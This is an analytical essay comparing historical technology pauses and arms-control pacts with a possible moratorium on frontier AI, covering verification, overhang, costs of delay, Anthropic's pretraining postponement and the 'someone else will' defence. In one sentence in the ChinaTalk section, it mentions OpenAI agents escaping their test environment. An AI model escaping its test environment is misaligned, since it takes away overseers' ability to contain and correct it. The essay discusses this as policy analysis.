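Some pacts outlasted a defector and others did not. The table compares them on the points that matter most for AI.

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of the forbidden work | What the defector gained | Lasting harm to all from one success? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A handful of laboratories | Complete, since the breach was a publication | Scientific credit | Yes, nobody could make the result secret again | The pact never formed |
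| Nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | Three parties, and France from 1960 | Explosions obvious, preparations hidden | Better-tested weapons | Little, apart from fallout | The United States resumed testing |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Many states | Hidden for over 14 years | Weapons of doubtful use | No | The treaty stayed in force |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories and clinics | Hidden until the announcement | Fame, then prison | No | No announced repeat |
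| CFC-11, from about 2013 | Many factories | Measurable in the air, but found after five years | Cheaper foam | Slight, a delay in ozone recovery | Emissions fell back by 2019 |
| North Korea's bomb, 2006 | A few dozen states | Tests obvious, enrichment hidden | A lasting deterrent | No, mainly a threat to its enemies | The treaty held |

In all six cases the defector managed to do what was forbidden. Four of the pacts held anyway, mainly because the other parties' reasons for restraint did not depend on what the defector did. The other two, fission secrecy and the test halt, were of little use to the remaining parties once one important actor refused to take part.

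Both failures involved only a few capable actors, so the outcomes do not fit the expectation that agreements fail when many actors are capable. They also do not fit the expectation that agreements last longer when violations are visible. The halt on nuclear testing ended when the Soviet Union tested bombs openly, while the convention against biological weapons survived a secret Soviet program.

Six cases are too few to support a firm rule. Even if they were a random sample of broken pacts, four survivals out of six would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from 22% to 96% (95% confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because each was chosen for a known breach, and so they can't be used to estimate how often parties break a halt. The fission case is also the only one in which a single success permanently changed the situation for everyone. If a single AI system could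 do that, it would matter little whether the pact survived.

### Technologies that nobody built

Wider surveys of technological restraint include cases with no defector. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and examines why. Maas put the list at about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more analysis. The list includes radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered also ended without a bomb.

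The reasons for restraint vary widely. Some governments feared the risks or kept to a treaty, but others ran short of money or fell into bureaucratic quarrels. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some explanations are open to dispute. One is that American drivers gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but weak batteries might explain as much. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas concludes only that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint.

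Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compiled a shorter list of valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed. The list covers about nine fields, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering, and relies on Grace's own guesses about the technologies' value. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of humans, for instance, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it.

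Grace's research group, AI Impacts, then studied three cases in more depth for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors that could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The cases are geoengineering, nuclear power and "challenge trials", which test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. But AI Impacts concedes in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that nobody knows how much of this any one actor could have captured, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to temptation. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, whereas an AI company can charge its customers.

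In many of these examples, some actors held back while others went ahead. Italy banned nuclear power, for example, while France built many reactors. AI Impacts warns that controls as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough if one AI system could endanger the whole world.

### The halt that nobody broke

The best example of complete compliance is the moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment, although at first he had seen no real danger in it.

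In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The halt lasted about seven months, until around 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under safety rules.

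Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists complained. No inspectors checked, so his claim rests largely on the absence of any known breach. But a secret breach would have been fairly pointless. Most of the field depended on public money, and, as Fredrickson explains, scientists earned credit by publishing their evidence for others to confirm. Publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach. In 1939 the same desire for credit had helped to break the fission pact, because that pact forbade publication itself.

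The halt also did not cover the most profitable work, so researchers could observe it without giving up the chance to profit. Scientists had just shown that bacteria could copy and read a gene from a frog, which suggested that bacteria might one day make human insulin. The 1974 letter asked only that such experiments with ordinary animal DNA "not be undertaken lightly". Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Both of the patent's named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter.

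Compliance looked less reliable once laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that had not yet been certified under the new safety rules. According to Yi, the researcher had mistaken it for an approved one, but the team kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the error. They eventually destroyed the material.

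Berg and others gave up experiments they wanted to do during the 1974 moratorium, but it demanded little of them and didn't last long. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes in which economic interests or moral convictions were at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes a similar point about AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The fears of 1974 also proved unfounded, as hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health.

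### Why arms control is rare

A halt that threatens larger interests needs inspections. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose secrets that the other needs for its defence. For example, an inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitor detects arming in a given period. A pact has to meet two conditions:

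τ must be high enough to deter cheating, and low enough that the monitor would not rather exploit what it learns than keep the pact.

No pact is possible if the first condition requires more openness than the second allows. Suppose a state has a 2% chance each month of secretly developing a weapon worth 30 to it, at a monthly cost of 0.1. Its expected gain from cheating is 0.5 a month (2% of 30, minus 0.1). If the state would lose a benefit worth 1 whenever the others caught it or it completed the weapon, inspectors would need about a 49% chance of catching it each month to deter it. If the weapon were worth 40, they would need 69%. A state that could safely give inspectors no more than a 60% chance could therefore join a pact if the weapon were worth 30, but not if it were worth 40.

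Coe and Vaynman find that a pact is always possible without the second condition, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a pact. So the prospect of a decisive advantage does not by itself rule out a moratorium, but it makes thorough inspection more necessary, which is a problem if inspection reveals too much.

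Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

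Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, much as Khrushchev later feared that they would discover Soviet weakness.

Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. While negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for more limited access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Vaynman argues in a later book that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can also make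 an agreement possible.

AI data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but harder than shipyards to inspect without revealing secrets. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research and military programmes. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley wants equipment that reports compliance and nothing else, though nobody knows whether it would withstand a hostile state. Even if it did, each side could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and use AI to infer more than the other meant to disclose.

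### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Restraint is harder for AI than for most of these technologies. Verfassungsblog lists features that helped earlier restraint, such as a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, or a single institution in charge. AI companies can sell each new model, and several of them compete. AI also advances too quickly for the pace of detection that worked in the past. The ozone treaty could withstand a breach that took five years to find, but a follower less than a year behind the leader in AI would have to be detected sooner.

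Much of the knowledge is also already public. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a forum post, argues that regulation prevents innovation much more easily than it prevents the spread of an existing technology. That favours halting development at the frontier over trying to recover what companies have already released. It also means that the longer governments wait, the more a moratorium resembles Szilard's effort to keep secret what had already been published.

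AI depends on scarce chips, which makes it easier to restrain than gene editing and more like nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think a ban on producing the material for a bomb is easier to verify than a ban on assembling one, because the production plants are large and few. The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons will weaken as training becomes more efficient.

The makers of AI would also face its worst dangers, whereas North Korea's bomb protects the government that built it. Grace argues that building a superintelligence likely to destroy the world would be as pointless as building a machine that nobody wants. But this deters only people who believe in the danger, and the French physicists of 1939 thought a bomb was a long way off.

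The closest precedent depends on who the defector is. A Chinese or American company that hid chips from its own government would resemble the foam factories, which officials could close once they knew about them. If China or the United States itself resumed training, the nuclear test halt would be a closer match, because each country's restraint depends heavily on the other's. But the United States could take months to respond in 1961–62 because it had a large arsenal, and a country that had stopped training AI might not have that long.

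### What the record leaves out

The historical record omits breaches that nobody discovered. The West learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme only because a scientist fled, and Iraq's programme came to light after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. A halt with no known breach may therefore have had one. If, for example, 30% of halts suffered a secret breach and half of those breaches eventually came to light, about 18% of the halts that appear unbroken would still have had one (0.15 out of 0.85). But a breach that was never discovered did not cause the other parties to leave, and a dangerous AI might reveal itself.

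Failed defectors are easy to overlook too. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq came very close to building nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and its programme ended after the war. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was a defector that others stopped in time. Adding more such attempts to the table would make defectors look less successful.

A count of successful bans has the opposite bias if it includes things that few people wanted. Nobody needed a bomb that could destroy a continent, so the absence of one is weak evidence that governments would forgo a weapon they wanted. Verfassungsblog warns against taking this argument too far, because people may dismiss a technology as unworkable when its developers abandoned it over the risks. Governments also tend to sign the treaties that are easiest to keep and to check, so existing treaties probably make compliance look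 easier than it would be for AI. But the same selection would apply to an AI moratorium if governments signed one, since they would presumably have found a form of inspection they could accept.

No survey of historical cases could include one in which a single defector built something that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weak evidence that one cannot happen.

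## Is a pause worth having if someone will eventually break it?

In all six historical cases, the defector did what the pact forbade. Suppose some state or company is also certain to break a moratorium on frontier AI by eventually building the forbidden system. The moratorium can still succeed if it is meant to gain time. It would be pointless only if it were meant to ensure that nobody ever builds the system.

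The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay for gaining time because developers need to make each generation of AI safe enough before they build the next. This takes time even if AI does most of the safety research. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often fail to face this need for time. If they accept that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, he argues, then opposing restraint means accepting extinction in those scenarios.

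### What a broken pause can achieve

Suppose a system built today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A defector who breaks the pause after three years still builds the system, but by then the risk has fallen to about 26% (50% × 0.8³). Even a one-year pause would have lowered it to 40%.

The value of a temporary pause depends on how much risk a year of research removes, which nobody has measured. Methods developed on today's models may not work on later ones, and whoever breaks the pause may not use them.

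The value of a pause also depends on what developers do with the time. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. In this model, almost all the benefit comes from the extra safety work. But the model caps how long any capability can be delayed, so it does not show what a long pause would achieve.

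### Does a pause favour the most reckless?

Careful developers are the most likely to comply with a pause, so whoever breaks it may be less careful than those who stopped. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% risk if its rival does. If the rival is certain to rush ahead, the country has a strong reason to rush too.

That comparison assumes that both would build now. Suppose instead that the country pauses and its rival finishes t years later, using the safety methods that researchers have found in the meantime. Let C be the risk if the careful country builds now, R the risk if the reckless one does, and r the fraction of the risk that each year of research removes. The pause lowers the risk if R(1 − r)^t is less than C, which means it has to last longer than

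t = ln(R/C) / −ln(1 − r).

| Risk if the careful party builds now | Risk if the reckless party builds now | Pause needed if research removes 10% a year | Pause needed if it removes 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 20% | 40% | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 1% | 40% | 35 years | 17 years |

The middle row uses figures from a comment on a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The commenter was explaining why a company that trusts itself more than its competitors would not stop alone. The last row shows that a developer very confident in its own methods would rarely think a pause worthwhile. Several rival developers may have that confidence, but they cannot all be more careful than each other.

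The table's figures also depend on the careful party being sure to finish first if it stays in the race. If it is instead one of five evenly matched companies, it has a 20% chance of finishing first. With the middle row's figures, leaving the race would raise the total risk by only 4 percentage points (20% of the 20-point difference). The company might make up for that by doing safety research that the other four use.

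The objection is strongest when the defector doesn't believe frontier AI is dangerous. It might ignore the safety methods developed during the pause, particularly if they were expensive, and would then have gained the lead with no safety benefit in return. The other developers would have to detect the breach and resume work in time to use those methods themselves.

Some people, including Amodei and Carlsmith, also worry about a defector's politics and about losing ground to authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

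### What happens to the unused chips?

If factories keep making AI chips during a pause, developers will have far more of them when they resume. Progress might then come so fast that society has no time to adapt. This build-up of unused potential is called an overhang.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without it, so the pause ends in a jump in AI capabilities and causes little lasting delay. In the other, they continue at their old pace from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays later progress by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

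How much a leader loses by pausing alone also depends on how fast it advances afterward. A leader that quickly catches up to where it would have been loses little of its lead, but its capabilities jump suddenly. One that resumes at its old pace avoids the jump but loses more of its lead. Critics who predict both a sudden jump and a permanent loss of the lead are therefore relying on conflicting assumptions.

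AI Impacts suggests asking how good a model would have been if someone in 2018 had trained it with as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown sixfold a year in recent years. If it had grown at that rate from 2018 to 2023, the 2018 model would have matched one trained in 2023 with about an eight-thousandth of the compute. In that case, a stockpile of chips would produce a much smaller jump if research had stopped as well.

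An overhang could still cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose developers are two years of work away from a dangerous system when they stop for two years. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so they have 16 times as much at the end. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the remaining work now takes six months. Safety researchers therefore get two years with today's models and six months with their more capable successors, rather than the two years with the successors they would have had without the pause. If a month with the later models is worth more than about 1.3 months with today's, the pause has left them worse off. The extra chips would also speed up safety research, which would make up for some of the loss.

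The parties could avoid most of this by limiting chip production during the pause, or by bringing stored chips back into use a few at a time. The second method works only if the pause ends as planned, because after a breach the other parties might rush to switch on all their stored chips. The more certain they are that somebody will break the pause, the more reason they have to limit production from the start.

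### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress mention new cures and abundant robotic labour among the possible benefits, and think nobody should take slowing down lightly. They still want the United States to prepare the option now, in case the risks turn out to be as serious as AI companies believe.

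A rough calculation shows how much harm a pause could do. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all deaths at once, which is the assumption most favorable to the pause's critics. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75% of the population, so it would be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 10 points, and the pause remains worthwhile for about 12 years. If the risk starts at 5%, the pause is worthwhile for only two years.

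This calculation leaves out people not yet born. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts them equally with the living, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Critics reply that this argument treats people alive today as replaceable.

People could keep using existing models during a pause on frontier development. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and economic growth if there were enough data centres to run them. The loss from a pause would therefore be only the extra benefits that stronger models would have brought.

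Critics of long pauses fear that a temporary halt would become permanent, because no developer can prove that a new model is safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors in what was meant to be a three-month halt. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. But critics who are sure that someone will break a moratorium have less reason to fear that it will be permanent.

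### What would it cost one country to slow down alone?

In its December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk asks what would happen if the United States slowed down and China did not. It considers two policies short of a complete halt that it thinks are politically possible and potentially effective.

The first would restrict what American companies can use to develop AI, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its lead.

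The Institute for Progress's estimates, that American labs have 16 times as much compute and that this alone should give them a 13-month lead, show roughly how this works. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, and copying recovers half of the resulting lead, restrictions would have these effects:

| Share of compute American labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
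|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| One-sixteenth | None | 0 | 0 |

Under a fixed ceiling, the American advantage would shrink whenever Chinese compute grew, so the loss would increase over time. The effect of restrictions on automated research is harder to estimate in months, since nobody knows how much they would slow a company down.

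Under the second policy, companies would keep developing AI at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap between American and Chinese labs, and perhaps widen it. If following American work saves Chinese labs about six months, and American labs keep their models private for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from.

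Release delays would have less effect on other ways of catching up with the leader, such as stealing model weights or hearing about new research methods. They also would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so they would do little about dangers that arise before release, such as when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with restrictions on compute.

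ChinaTalk also warns that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like, and that estimates of how much China gains by following vary widely. Its conclusion that the United States could regulate its own companies without first getting China's agreement applies to a slowdown. MIRI and Gan estimate that a total American halt would use up the lead in roughly 6 to 12 months.

### Why a six-week delay may amount to three days

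A pause can cause a delay much shorter than the pause itself, as Anthropic's case shows. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated the resulting delay at two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of postponed training.

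Lifland's main reason is that research and development did not stop. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing but thought it would make up for only part of the delay.

Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) show that this can make a model much more capable without new pretraining. The postponed run should benefit from better methods too. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress have the same effect as about 23% more compute, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have in November.

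Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, because the wait recurs with every new model and slows the use of AI to build its successors. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

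The six-week delay may still have made the next model safer. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to areas such as safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check when pretraining was due to begin or when it actually begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly.

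Anthropic seems to have lost more by holding back a finished model. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June.

### Does "someone else will" excuse taking part?

People who build AI sometimes defend their work by saying that others would do it if they refused. The defence combines a factual claim, that refusing would change nothing, with a moral claim, that taking part is therefore acceptable.

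The claim that someone else will do the work anyway is rarely entirely true. When a researcher refuses a job, the employer has to find someone else, perhaps at a higher salary, and may end up hiring fewer people. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, the supply of researchers grows by s% and employers cut hiring by d%. In a simple competitive market, each refusal reduces the number of people doing the work by d/(s + d). If s is 0.5 and d is 1, the reduction is two-thirds of a person, and it is larger when the skill is scarcer and the person is harder to replace.

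Philosophers disagree about what follows if the replacement is complete. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer too quick, because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. William MacAskill, however, argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that someone who takes well-paid work in a morally controversial industry and gives the money away may do more good than someone who refuses.

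In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Parfit argued that both acted wrongly, even though the victim would have died if only one had fired, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. If five companies race to build a dangerous system and any one of them would finish without the others, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not prevent it. By Parfit's reasoning, this does not excuse any of them, because the system would not be built if all five stopped.

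Amodei's defence of Anthropic is closer to George's case. He argues that Anthropic's careful development of AI makes the whole industry safer than it would be without the company. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also admits that being in the lead speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could set an example from second place. If the extra speed adds more danger than the example removes, the defence fails even by utilitarian standards.

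Carlsmith lists several reasons for a developer to drop out of a race that will continue without it. The developer may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, even if someone else will. It may hope to reduce the pressure on the others slightly, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It can also keep doing safety research that the remaining developers can use, though they will still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

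Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade used the same defence in the 1790s, arguing that other nations would take it over. Prime Minister William Pitt asked in 1792 how the trade could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because trading in slaves was wrong whatever anyone else did, whereas the case against building frontier AI rests mostly on the danger it adds. Britain banned its own trade in 1807. Other countries continued theirs for decades, while Britain used treaties and its navy to press them to stop.
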